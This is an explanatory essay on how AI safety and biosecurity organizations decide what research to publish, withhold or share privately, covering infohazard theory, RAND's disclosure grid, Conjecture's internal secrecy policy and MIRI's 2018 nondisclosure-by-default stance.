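# Redaction, private review and disclosure policies for sensitive AI risk material

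## What counts as sensitive and what a disclosure policy decides

A disclosure policy sets out what to publish, what to show only to chosen readers and what to withhold. Governments have long had such policies for military research, and biologists have argued for decades over whether they need them too. AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, needs them because describing a danger clearly enough to help people guard against it may also help someone cause it. Many researchers in the field also fear the pace of AI progress, so they may hesitate to publish a result that most engineers would share readily, such as a cheaper way to train a model.

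### Information hazards

The field takes its basic term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard, or "infohazard", as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could do harm directly or "enable some agent to cause harm." The definition excludes false information, however damaging. The harm may affect only some people. In Bostrom's examples, a job applicant loses out because a rival knew more, and a fugitive faces an information hazard, from the fugitive's point of view, if the police might learn where to look.

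Bostrom sorted these hazards by how the information is transferred and, separately, by the damage it does. Three of the six modes of transfer matter most for decisions about publishing. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable reader can fill in alone; sometimes showing that something is possible is enough help. An attention hazard arises when someone points to one potent possibility among many, even one already in print, because this shortens an adversary's long search for the best way to do harm. The other three modes are a template that others imitate, a signal that reveals something about its sender, and vivid wording that provokes reactions dry prose would not. The types of damage range from strengthening military enemies to spoiling film endings, and include the "development hazard", the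 risk that progress in some field gives people new capabilities with bad consequences. A capability insight in AI, meaning an idea or technique that would make AI systems more powerful or quicker to build, is a development hazard.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of attention hazards from the history of biological weapons. When Western powers publicly renounced such weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took it as a sign that the weapons were useful and developed its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons program. So an author cannot clear a text merely by checking that every fact in it is already public.

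However, Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, since ignorance has its own dangers and restrictions on information have often served special interests. The paper's last pages present two views. The first is that scholars should think harder about which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or even impede, and should bring in outsiders because scholars tend to favor their own fields. The second is that true information can do harm, but free inquiry still leaves people better off on balance. Bostrom did not choose between them, and called it an open question whether more knowledge is safer. He added that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard, because norms of truthful reporting are fragile and convenient exceptions could erode them.

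### Infohazard or exfohazard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected to using "infohazard" for facts like the DNA sequence of smallpox. Learning the sequence does no harm to the person who learns it, but society is worse off if many people can get it (Yudkowsky, 2022, *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*). Yudkowsky wanted to keep the word for information a person would ask not to be told, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. That use had given the word "strange and mystical connotations", which Yudkowsky did not want attached to the ordinary practice of keeping dangerous facts secret. For such facts, Yudkowsky first tried "sociohazard", then preferred a reader's suggestion, "outfohazard", and finally chose "exfohazard".

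The new word, "exfohazard", has been adopted unevenly. One later reviewer of the post had never heard it, and reported that people in biodefense do use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense; another reviewer used "exfohazard" a lot. *Can knowledge hurt you?* (2025) treats it as a synonym for what the researcher Anders Sandberg called external information hazards, and includes military plans and corporate trade secrets among them. That is much broader than Yudkowsky intended, since a leaked trade secret may hurt one firm and leave everyone else better off. Policy writers have mostly kept "infohazard". The AI safety company Conjecture, for example, published an "internal infohazard policy" two weeks after Yudkowsky's post.

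The quarrel matters in practice because when one word covers both harm to everyone and harm to oneself, a person can hide something embarrassing by presenting it as a danger to everyone. Whichever word a group adopts, it can prevent this by requiring people to state what the harm is and who would suffer it.

### Four kinds of material

In AI safety the sensitive material is of roughly four kinds, and the case for holding it back differs a good deal between them.

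Methods of mass harm are the clearest case of sensitive material. Saying that a laboratory has a protocol for growing a dangerous bacterium is harmless if the protocol itself is left out. How much danger the protocol would add depends on who might read it. If the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, as Lewis and colleagues argue, they probably know the easy parts already, and sharing those parts mainly helps defenders. If they are many and unskilled, even an easy insight could help them, because most would never reach it alone.

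Capability insights are different because they can do harm without anyone intending it. Suppose a technique lets developers train the same model with half the computing power. The readers who would act on it are other AI developers, most of them well-meaning, and the harm, if there is any, is that powerful systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them. For this reason, Conjecture's policy counts information that hastens artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) as an infohazard. Bostrom made a related argument about weapons. If a country's secrets leak faster the further ahead it gets, inventing faster may not extend its lead and may only bring both sides more destructive weapons sooner. By that reasoning, a leading AI laboratory might do well to slow its discoveries as well as its publications. But Bostrom only suggested that secrets might leak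 this way and did not measure the rate.

Weaknesses in systems now in use are also sensitive, such as a bug that lets an old password open a bank account. The finder tells the company and keeps the bug secret until it is fixed. Publishing it then does little harm and teaches other programmers something. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, says in its published reading notes on the subject that defenders can fix a software flaw easily, but a new pathogen is hard to defend against, so publication helps them far less. It adds that AI misuse often works on social systems, which can't be fixed quickly. Norms from computer security may therefore suit AI less well than they seem to.

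The rest are commercial secrets, such as what a company pays for its chips or the launch date of its next product. Bostrom classed these as competitive hazards, which harm the firm but may not harm the public. The categories overlap. A training trick is both a capability insight and a trade secret, so a company that cuts it from a report can truthfully cite public safety while also protecting its lead. An outsider who sees only the redacted report cannot tell which reason mattered more.

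### The choices open to a holder

*Information hazards*, a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, has perhaps the fullest list of what a person can do with such material. Its options for the person's own work reduce to six.

- Publish in full. The Australian government judged this the safer course in 2001 for an experiment on a mouse virus with an alarming result, largely because another group might otherwise repeat it without seeing the danger.
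- Publish in part, leaving out the method or the data. The author then has to check whether a reader could rebuild the missing piece from what remains.
- Share with a few people, either for their opinion on wider release or so that they can build defenses.
- Delay until something changes, typically until a fix exists.
- Withhold, with no date in view.
- Stop the work, so that the hazardous result never comes into being.

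Convergence Analysis adds measures aimed at other people, such as monitoring whether another group is close to the same result and warning them if so.

The last choice on the list is available only to people who plan ahead. In September 2011 a Dutch virologist described new work on bird flu at a conference, but a US advisory board did not recommend against publishing it until the manuscript had gone to a journal. A moratorium and many international meetings followed. Lewis and colleagues conclude from this case that researchers should try to foresee hazardous results before they start. A late public dispute over whether to suppress a finding draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous.

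### What the rules have to settle

An organization needs a procedure for choosing among these options. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) gives an unusually explicit one, though it concerns biology. Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues wrote it for the Meselson Center, a group at the American research organization RAND that works on biological threats.

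The lead researcher fills in a short form with the project proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of the start or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first, and repeats both at the end. The center's leadership makes the decision and can convene an advisory board of inside and outside experts for hard cases. Both researchers and managers have biases. Bostrom thought scholars were biased toward their own fields, and he also quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on the opposite bias, in which people whose status depends on access to secrets readily see danger in publication.

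Convergence Analysis proposes a test that asks first how potent the information is (how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long) and then how rare it is, meaning whether others already have it or soon will. Hiding potent information that everyone has, such as the fact that nuclear weapons are possible, is pointless, and effort should go into controlling the materials instead. Attention hazards are a reason not to give rarity too much weight, since a fact can sit unnoticed in a library for years until someone points to it. Lewis and colleagues would have the holder compare how much the information helps people who would do harm with how much it helps people who would prevent it, and ask which form of release leaves the first group worst off.

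In RAND's test, researchers score the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences from 1 to 5, and the averages place the project on a five-by-five grid. A likelihood of 3 with a consequence of 2 means publishing the results without the methods or sensitive data. Higher scores mean sharing only with selected readers who need to know, and the highest mean not doing the research. RAND acknowledges that the grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. It therefore asks for especially careful judgment on events that are unlikely but very grave, which are most of what concerns people worried about AI catastrophe.

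A disclosure policy also has to specify who may know the information. Conjecture, for instance, labels its projects secret, private or public. Such labels restrict people inside an organization more effectively than the outsiders they tell. One expert whom the RAND team consulted warned that information is very hard to contain once a government has it, even on a need-to-know basis.

Reversing a decision to withhold material needs its own procedure, or a temporary hold becomes permanent because no one revisits it. Partnership on AI's *Publication norms* describes an extreme model from nuclear weapons research, the "born secret" approach, under which information about these weapons is secret from the start and becomes public, if ever, only after a formal evaluation. Repeating RAND's forms at the end of a project is a less strict procedure that gives the center a set time to change its first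 answer before publication.

Institutions also have to decide what to tell outsiders. The RAND paper suggests that they consider publishing anonymized case summaries or overall statistics. Saying too little can cause problems even among colleagues. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an essay on biosecurity work in the effective altruism movement, reports that senior people set different thresholds for what counts as hazardous, which makes it hard for juniors to learn what they may say. Saying too much can also do harm, because an adversary who notices an effort to conceal an idea may conclude that it is worth having.

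### Why release and withholding are not symmetrical

Most of these procedures lean toward caution, and the main argument for this is that publication can't be undone. Once a text is public, readers copy it and remember it, whereas a person who withholds it can usually publish it later. Convergence Analysis applies the same argument to the whole range of options, since a holder can often move from a cautious option to a more open one, for example from a few readers to everyone. The danger of a wrong release also grows with the number of people who could each release something alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If the holder is unsure and waiting would do little harm, waiting is the better choice.

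Delaying disclosure can do harm that is as irreversible as a leak, because defenders cannot recover the time they lose. Silence also keeps the choice open only until someone else publishes. Secrecy can do slower harm too. Kantrowitz argued that openness, at least in peacetime, makes a country stronger even in narrowly military terms. Nonlinear's notes summarize an essay that similarly argues that a secret project loses outside critics, settles its disputes by internal politics and comes to tolerate waste. The note-taker remarked that the essay gave no examples, and asked why private companies, which also keep their product plans secret, do not fail in the same way. The evidence that suppression backfires by drawing attention is also thin, because the cases in which suppression worked remain unseen.

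Withholding information about the toxin that causes botulism had a better-documented cost. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of the toxin that they said no existing antitoxin could neutralize. The journal let them publish without the genetic sequence because no treatment was known. Lewis and colleagues say the restriction also sharply limited how many groups could work on a treatment, though they infer the resulting delay rather than measure it. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism, they found that the toxin was less novel than first reported and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it.

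## Secret, private and public: classifying projects inside an organization

The journal in the botulism case had to decide about one genetic sequence, but a group doing AI research faces the same kind of choice constantly, often over half-formed ideas, so its staff need rules they can apply themselves. Vanessa Kosoy (2020) called for such rules in *Needed*. Kosoy works on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and pointed out that alignment researchers occasionally find things that would also make AI more capable. Kosoy wanted the rules to cover which results researchers should publish, whom they should ask, and whether they may show a withheld result to a few people or go on experimenting in secret. Some organizations might already have had such rules, but as far as Kosoy knew they did not share them. Kosoy wanted alignment researchers to debate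 the rules together, because groups that each act reasonably alone can still produce a bad outcome collectively.

The fullest public answer came two years later from Conjecture, a company formed in March 2022. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the document Conjecture's staff worked under, except for a part on computer security. Kosoy was among the outsiders who commented on it beforehand. The company published it partly so that others could hold it accountable for following the policy, and partly because organizations with similar rules can talk more freely to each other.

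### What the policy covers

The policy binds employees, interns and outside collaborators, and it covers only capability insights. Conjecture explicitly excludes reputational and public-relations hazards, so nobody can legitimately use the policy to hide an embarrassing result. To hide other kinds of information, the company has to explicitly extend the scope. The narrow scope also leaves a gap, since the policy would not cover a method of mass harm found during testing.

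Conjecture lists five things that staff should presume hazardous to disclose. Three are code that trains networks faster, a technique that does so, and a specific theory that leads to such techniques. The other two concern techniques that are already published. Staff may not let outsiders learn that the company has used one to speed up training, or even that it is interested in doing so. Both disclosures are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense.

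The rules are mainly a defense against accidents. Conjecture left spies to separate security policies.

### The three levels

A secret project has a written list of the individuals who may know about it, and the list can include people outside the company. A private project has a list of groups that may know about it, such as the AI safety organizations Conjecture and Redwood Research. Anyone may hear about a public project, though staff should still use some discretion.

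Conjecture applies these labels to whole projects and code repositories where it can, because individual ideas are very hard to track. This hides more than necessary, but staff can remember one secret project more easily than a hundred secret facts. The company tells staff to use the private level sparingly, since group boundaries are vague and nobody has time to record every conversation.

Each secret or private project has an access document, which records who knows about it and which details they may share more widely. Members can "whitelist" a detail only if everyone who knows the secret agrees. The detail then becomes private rather than public, and everything else about the project stays secret. The access document is a small security risk, since anyone who stole it would know whom to approach, but without it members would not know whom they may talk to.

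One person at Conjecture, the infohazard coordinator, has access to every secret and private project and settles doubtful cases. In 2022 this was Connor Leahy, the chief executive, with three colleagues named as successors in order. Conjecture also wanted whoever runs the company to know what it is working on and what it is deliberately leaving alone.

### One project from start to publication

Suppose Dana, a researcher at Conjecture, is studying how networks store facts and notices that one of her measurements might show which training examples a network could skip, which could make training faster. This hypothetical example uses Conjecture's actual rules.

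Dana asks Leahy to start a secret project. Anyone may ask, and Leahy says yes by default; he can refuse only by showing that the matter is too complicated to accept at once. They discuss what the project covers, where information about it already exists, who knows and who should know, and which level fits. Dana then moves her notes into a folder that only people on the access document can open, which for now means her and Leahy. She should discuss the project aloud where possible, because written messages leave traces.

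Dana, a project leader, needs to add an engineer, Omar, to the list. She tells everyone already on it and gives them a chance to object. If someone objects, Leahy decides. If nobody does, Leahy can still veto Omar, but should do so only when private information makes him a bad choice.

At a conference, a researcher from another laboratory tells Omar about an idea very close to the secret. He is allowed to listen and find out how far along she is. He is not allowed to trade ideas with her, however good the opportunity, because she is not on the list and adding her takes time, a delay that Conjecture regards as a feature.

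After some months the effect proves real but small, and Dana wants advice from Redwood. Every member and Leahy must agree before the project can move from secret to private. Before talking to anyone at Redwood, Dana checks whether somebody there already knows. She then explains the hazard to her contact and says which groups have access. Afterwards she tells her colleagues that she has shared it.

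If she then wants to publish, every member has to agree again, and they must also consult trusted people outside the company and win over a strong majority of them. Conjecture did not say how large a strong majority is. It was still recruiting these reviewers when the policy came out, and named Yudkowsky and three other well-known alignment researchers, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, as examples of people it had in mind. Oddly, the rule for this last step does not mention the coordinator, so Leahy has a say only if having access to a project makes someone a member.

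Tightening a label is possible but awkward. Once Dana's paper is public, Conjecture assumes it will stay public. If a private project starts to look more dangerous than expected, a member can propose making it secret, but has to persuade the coordinator and usually the project leader. The company then tells everyone who knows about the project, where feasible, that it is now secret, has them read the policy and adds their names to the list. This process may attract attention, so Conjecture reserves it for particularly sensitive cases.

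The steps toward release have a drawback, which a reader pointed out in a comment on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The more people know a secret, the harder it is to declassify. If each member independently agrees to a change nine times in ten, three members all agree 73% of the time and ten members only 35%. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one overcautious member can hold back something that everyone else thinks is safe.

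Conjecture had set no deadlines, and another commenter, from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, expected that outside reviewers would make decisions take months instead of days. The commenter suggested recruiting reviewers who promise to vote within, say, a month. The commenter also thought the coordinator should answer a request to share something private on the same day, decide on a new collaborator within two days and give a view on a change of level within five working days.

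### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture keeps secrets even from its own staff because, in its words, "trust does not scale". If each person independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, the chance that *n* people all do so is *pⁿ*. Conjecture calculated this for thirty people, and the same formula gives the figures for a project of five.

| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Five people all do | Thirty people all do |
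|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Thirty people would keep a secret as well as five people who are each 99% reliable only if each of the thirty had at most about a 1 in 600 chance of leaking it.

Conjecture chose these values of *p* as illustrations and did not measure them. It also assumed, without saying so, that people leak independently, which is probably false. People at one company share training, habits and a chat server, so their lapses are likely to coincide, which raises the chance that nobody leaks. If either everyone keeps quiet or everyone talks, thirty people who are each 95% likely to keep the secret will keep it 95% of the time instead of 21%. If instead no two people ever leaked together, their individual risks would add up. Thirty people at 99% would then leak 30% of the time, a little more than the 26% under independence, and at 95%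 the risks would total more than 100%, making a leak certain. The 21% could therefore be anything from zero to 95%. The argument for small groups still holds, because adding a person can't make a leak less likely unless it changes how the others behave.

People may guard a secret less carefully once dozens of others know it, in which case large groups do worse than the formula predicts. The chance of keeping a secret also falls over time. If each person has a 99% chance of staying silent for one year, and each year is independent of the last, five people have only about a 60% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. Conjecture noted, with evident irony, that this is less of a problem for anyone who expects powerful AI soon.

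Loneliness can also lower *p*. Conjecture's staff were mostly young immigrants who socialized with their coworkers, largely by talking about their projects, and the company thought a stressed or isolated person was more likely to talk. It considered telling a project member's trusted friend the outline of a secret project, and no more, so that the friend could offer emotional support. The friend could also leak the secret. In the table's terms, adding a sixth person to a group of five who are each 95% reliable lowers the chance of keeping the secret from 77% to 74%. But if companionship makes all six people 96% reliable, the chance is 78%. Conjecture listed this and similar measures as possibilities and did not promise any of them.

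### Admitting that secrets exist

Conjecture expects its staff to be honest about keeping secrets, which it calls "meta-honesty". If someone asks directly, staff should say that the company has a policy of keeping certain things secret and explain why, but they do not have to volunteer this. In advice attached to the policy, Conjecture suggests that it is usually easier and safer to avoid implying that infohazards exist and to talk about other work. This advice is compatible with meta-honesty but weakens it, because an outsider who does not know to ask may leave believing that the public projects are the only ones. Conjecture did publish the policy, which gives everyone a reason to ask.

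Such a question is hard to answer well on the spot. One reader of Conjecture's policy suggested drafting approved statements in advance, so that people who know the secret can check what each one reveals and staff can rehearse them. The reader conceded that a collection of these statements would be highly sensitive.

### Penalties and mistakes

Anyone who intentionally leaks a secret, including a senior leader, is to be dismissed immediately. Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that restate the policy. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional and must let the people who know the secret see the process. If Leahy is suspected, the next person in the line of succession judges the case, possibly with outside reviewers.

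Conjecture treats mistakes differently from deliberate leaks. It expected some mistakes, promised to be especially lenient in the first months, and asked staff to report them quickly so that it could improve the rules. Someone who accidentally reveals something in conversation should tell the project leader and the coordinator before going back to the people who heard it. This is sensible, because hurriedly asking listeners to forget a remark shows them which part mattered. However, the policy depends on people being willing to report their own mistakes, and the person they report to also judges whether the leak was deliberate.

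### Criteria, power and trust

The policy has much more procedure than criteria, as at least one reader complained when it came out. For judging whether a particular idea is hazardous, it offers the five examples and a default of secrecy for any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities. It also lets staff discuss an idea normally if the idea is useful for alignment and very unlikely to boost capabilities. The project leader and the coordinator decide the rest. Conjecture said it would write better guidelines for choosing a level after trying the policy for some months.

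Better criteria may be hard to write. One person who replied to Kosoy in 2020 argued that new insights are almost by definition unexpected, so judging the details of each case will work better than a rule made in advance. Kosoy still thought a rule of thumb could direct attention to the right things. People using it would consider how much a result contributes to something that powerful AI still lacks, how close it is to practical use, and how surprising it is. But a good list of what powerful AI still lacks may itself be a capability insight. Keeping the guidelines secret would solve that problem but make them much harder to debate or spread.

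Another reply proposed a numerical test that treats safety progress and capabilities progress as quantities racing toward unknown thresholds. Under this test, a small contribution helps if it adds more safety per unit of capability than the rest of the world's research does. Kosoy objected that this is too generous to a group whose work is usually far better than average. Such a group should hold back a result that barely beats the world's ratio, because releasing it uses up time in which the group could produce much better ones. The test helps show what the argument is about, but nobody can measure either quantity. RAND's later grid for biology at least gives researchers scores to fill in, though these are also guesses.

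The Lightcone reader of Conjecture's policy pointed out that Leahy, the coordinator, has nobody to think through the company's strategy with if no one else knows everything, and recommended that two people know all the secrets. A more serious worry is that employees who do not know what half the company is doing cannot tell whether it is making AI more dangerous. The policy limits the coordinator's power. Leahy has to follow the same whitelisting rules as everyone else, needs a reason to refuse a request for secrecy, and cannot make a secret project private if even one member objects. But only the people on a project can use these checks, and because the defaults favor secrecy, the share of the company's work that only Leahy can see as a whole is likely to grow.

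Outside the company, the policy relies on reputation. Conjecture admitted that trust between organizations rested mostly on the threat of permanent damage to a leaker's name, and judged this enough in so small a field. That was reasonable while the field was a few hundred people who knew each other, but it was about to grow quickly. Omega.22, a pseudonymous critic of the company, later objected that the policy has no legal force and is therefore weaker than the corporate governance of OpenAI or Anthropic. The nondisclosure agreements bind employees, but they do not stop the company's leaders from changing their minds about what to publish.

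Reputation also works badly when people can't agree on what counts as a leak. A person who hears a secret may already have known it, or may work it out independently a month later. Some alignment researchers have proposed a clause that leaves such a person free to talk. Without it, hearing a secret could only harm the listener, and sensible people would refuse to listen. The published policy has no such clause, and adding one would create a loophole, since outsiders can rarely check when somebody first had an idea.

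### What happened afterwards

Conjecture promised to review the policy every quarter. The whole staff would discuss what had gone well or badly, and project leaders would update their access documents. One reader of the policy asked for a public follow-up in six months, while noting that such a report might itself leak information. There seems to be no published account of the quarterly reviews.

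The closest available evidence is a progress report from four months after the policy was published. In *Conjecture*, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) confirmed that the policy bound all employees and that many people and organizations had praised it. No other organization had publicly committed to anything similar, and they knew of only one that had done so privately. They added that other developers kept releasing more capable systems and showed no sign of slowing down. They gave no figures for secret projects, refused requests or leaks, so the report shows something about whether others adopted the policy but provides almost no evidence of whether the policy worked. A company could publish these totals each year without naming any project.

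In the same report, Leahy and colleagues say they spent too long polishing their research. They committed to publishing faster, except for infohazards, and to accepting that some of what they published would be "stupid". A clear list of what is secret can in principle make people more willing to share everything else, but the company offered no evidence that it did.

### Other organizations' rules

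Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its approach only in outline. In 2023 it said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases through a formal infohazard review. It declined to discuss in detail what it considers safe to publish, saying that doing so would be irresponsible.

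The question that prompted this answer shows why a list of safe topics would not work. Stanford researchers had just published Hyena, a network design meant to process long texts with much less computation, and had credited research on how existing networks work internally as an inspiration. That research, some of it Anthropic's own, counts as safety work. A rule that approved everything labeled as safety work would not have accounted for this connection, and a reviewer reading those papers one at a time might well have missed it.

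Anthropic's outline is hard to assess from outside, because a company with only a token review could publish the same few sentences. Conjecture's document at least shows who can veto what. One suggested compromise is to show the full procedure to an outside auditor, who would say publicly whether it is any good. Newer written rules mostly cover what companies tell the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, commits the company to publishing risk reports with some sensitive details redacted.

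Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that Tamsin Leake founded in 2023 to do mathematical alignment research, borrowed from Conjecture's policy. On Orthogonal's fundraising page, Leake calls that policy a sensible precedent for sharing information internally and names "locked posts" as the default for publishing externally. The launch announcement had instead named "unlisted posts", which do not appear in a site's listings but which anyone can read if someone forwards them the link. Leake has unlisted some posts over worries that people were careless with exfohazards.

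A year later, Leake (2024) went much further in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, arguing that nearly all research on AI is potentially hazardous and belongs in private conversation between trusted alignment researchers. Leake reasoned that building some superintelligence is much easier than building a safe one, and that far more people, with far more money, are attempting the easier task. On this view, sorting projects into levels has little point because almost all of them would end up in the same one. Kosoy, by contrast, had argued that researchers should publish most of their results for most of the field's history, because they need each other's work as long as no single group can build safe AI alone. In Kosoy's view, the case for secrecy becomes stronger only near the end, when one group might be able to do so.

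## Keeping research internal by default: MIRI from 2018

Six years before Leake's appeal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had already made most of its research private. Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. MIRI (2024) says it turned to the alignment problem in about 2003. On Thanksgiving Day 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base such a decision on a specific benefit to safety.

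MIRI's rule requires a reason to publish, whereas scientists ordinarily publish unless somebody gives them a reason not to. The difference matters most for results that nobody argues about. Under MIRI's rule, a harmless finding of modest interest stays unpublished, as does a finding whose author is too busy to make the case for it, though both would ordinarily reach a journal. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness in AI. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful at least because it would generate data about its consequences.

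Soares did not describe secrecy levels like Conjecture's or a formal test for release. MIRI made exceptions. A newly hired researcher wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI had agreed to leave a whole research agenda public. A commenter replied that a project should be public, without any bureaucracy, if everyone on it thinks it obviously should be.

### The danger of a good theory

MIRI's research aimed at what Soares called "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Students today can avoid the nonsense that the best mathematicians of 1700 talked about infinity, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. MIRI wanted to do the same for ideas such as aiming an AI at a goal. From 2017 it was also looking for new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand and direct.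 These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. Soares named the broad themes of this work but withheld the technical details.

If the work succeeded, would publishing it speed up AI? Soares used two analogies to explain why MIRI could not tell.

Computers round numbers, and the small errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic tracks these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, so a square-root routine given a quantity between 4 and 9 returns the bounds 2 and 3. It took careful thought to invent, and it only guarantees how large the error can be, without making any calculation faster. If alignment theory is like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible, because the guarantee protects only the people who adopt it.

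The people who developed machine learning relied on probability theory, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms, even though the theory cannot itself pick out a cat in a photograph and a programmer can build a network that does so while hardly thinking about probability. If alignment theory contributes in the same indirect way, publishing it might eventually make AI more powerful in ways that its authors did not have in mind. Soares thought it could take five or ten years to find out where an insight leads, and concluded that MIRI should be prepared for very long delays.

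This worry is smaller if powerful AI is close. If existing methods are nearly enough to build it, a new theory has no time to influence them and would mainly matter for any direct help it gives to safety. MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

Soares said he was only conveying what he believed, and did not expect the argument to persuade every rational person in his position. It is hard to know where the argument stops applying, because almost any basic research could turn out to resemble probability theory. The analogy therefore doesn't help researchers decide which results to release. Waiting also helps only if the people who wait learn something. It took many researchers a long time to turn probability theory into machine learning, and a small group that kept such a theory to itself might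 never foresee its dangerous uses.

### Closed rooms and unfinished ideas

MIRI's other reasons depend much less on whether the research is really dangerous. Soares reported that he and many other researchers shied away from ideas whose effect on AI capabilities they had not yet thought through. Checking every idea takes a lot of effort, so they were avoiding many ideas, possibly including the best ones. MIRI had tried "closed" retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out except perhaps after a long and irritating process that everyone supported. Researchers said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely there. With nondisclosure as the default, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only before wider release, which would help even if their fears proved unfounded.

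The evidence for this observation is thin, consisting of the researchers' own impressions, without numbers or a comparison group, and better brainstorming need not lead to better results. Retreats also differ from office life in ways unrelated to secrecy. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) notes that small retreats seem to produce unusually good conversations, presumably in large part because they are new and short. Many of its researchers had spent that year living and working together in rural areas because of the pandemic, and felt that research went faster there. So working in a quiet house with a few colleagues may explain part of the benefit MIRI had credited to secrecy. The flinching itself is more plausible. A reader who knew biosecurity work commented on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, that keeping what they think about separate from what they discuss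 also places a real burden on people in that field.

Writing for outsiders also takes time and attention. Soares compared MIRI to startups that work in secret to stay focused, and wanted researchers to stop worrying about whether an idea was persuasive or easy to defend. He did not consider this a major reason on its own.

Finally, Soares thought that outsiders would gain little from MIRI's early results. His example was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which MIRI had published after checking it for danger. Engineers had no use for it, and many who read MIRI's papers misunderstood why it had done the work. Soares thought MIRI's current work was at best like Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism. Outsiders could wait for it, just as most scientists could safely wait for James Clerk Maxwell to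 reduce Faraday's notes to a few equations.

Together, these reasons can justify withholding almost anything. A result that is useful to others may be dangerous, and writing up any other result is a waste of time. The two reasons are consistent, since an idea can be useless today and important in ten years. But a group that accepts both will rarely feel obliged to publish a result, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led the group to withhold it.

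### Five predicted costs

Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, help people working elsewhere, get feedback and raise money. Keeping secrets would also be a social and practical burden. MIRI planned to work hard on recruiting and was not very worried about slowing others down. It expected to face the other drawbacks in full, but still thought its research would go significantly faster overall.

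MIRI aimed to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019. In its review of 2018, it reported three hires so far and said the total would likely be six to eight. MIRI announced the policy only in late November, so the shortfall is weak evidence of the policy's effect on hiring. The review also shows how MIRI planned to find people who could not read its work. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists, which led to one full-time hire and four interns, and it spent about $170,000 on internships for nine people. These methods work less well for people who are years away from applying. A reader of the announcement pointed out that a student who might join MIRI in five years prepares by reading what it publishes, and asked MIRI to release at least rough scraps once it was confident they were safe.

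The loss to other researchers is harder to measure. A doctoral student working on related problems expected to be frustrated by rediscovering what MIRI already knew, but thought the policy might still be right. Another reader saw some value in duplication, because separate alignment teams might catch each other's errors. NASA has had three teams write the same software independently, since they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. However, NASA compares the three teams' results, which isn't possible when results stay private.

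MIRI's public work continued, and included Kosoy's theory of how to reason when the true hypothesis may not be among those considered. But it no longer gave a good picture of MIRI's research as a whole. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's older mathematical program, had predicted how much progress it would make in 2018 in five areas. Judged by published work alone, two areas matched his prediction and three fell short. MIRI explained that more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so this comparison did not reflect its overall progress. It then stopped registering such predictions because it could not foresee what it would disclose. This removed a public check on MIRI's judgment, a drawback that Soares had not listed.

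The clearest evidence of lost feedback comes from a later MIRI project. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa said the project was secret because the team believed Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking was good for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, it might spread through them to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa thought the team had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. When they did consult an outside researcher, the researcher found enough problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them earlier. This is one participant's hindsight, but it describes an actual decision, Kwa's departure, that secrecy delayed.

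Kwa suggested working in public until a project starts producing impressive results and then going private, since a breakthrough is unlikely to come all at once. This nearly reverses MIRI's default. Its safety depends on whether dangerous ideas look impressive early. Soares feared ideas like those of probability theory, which might look harmless for years.

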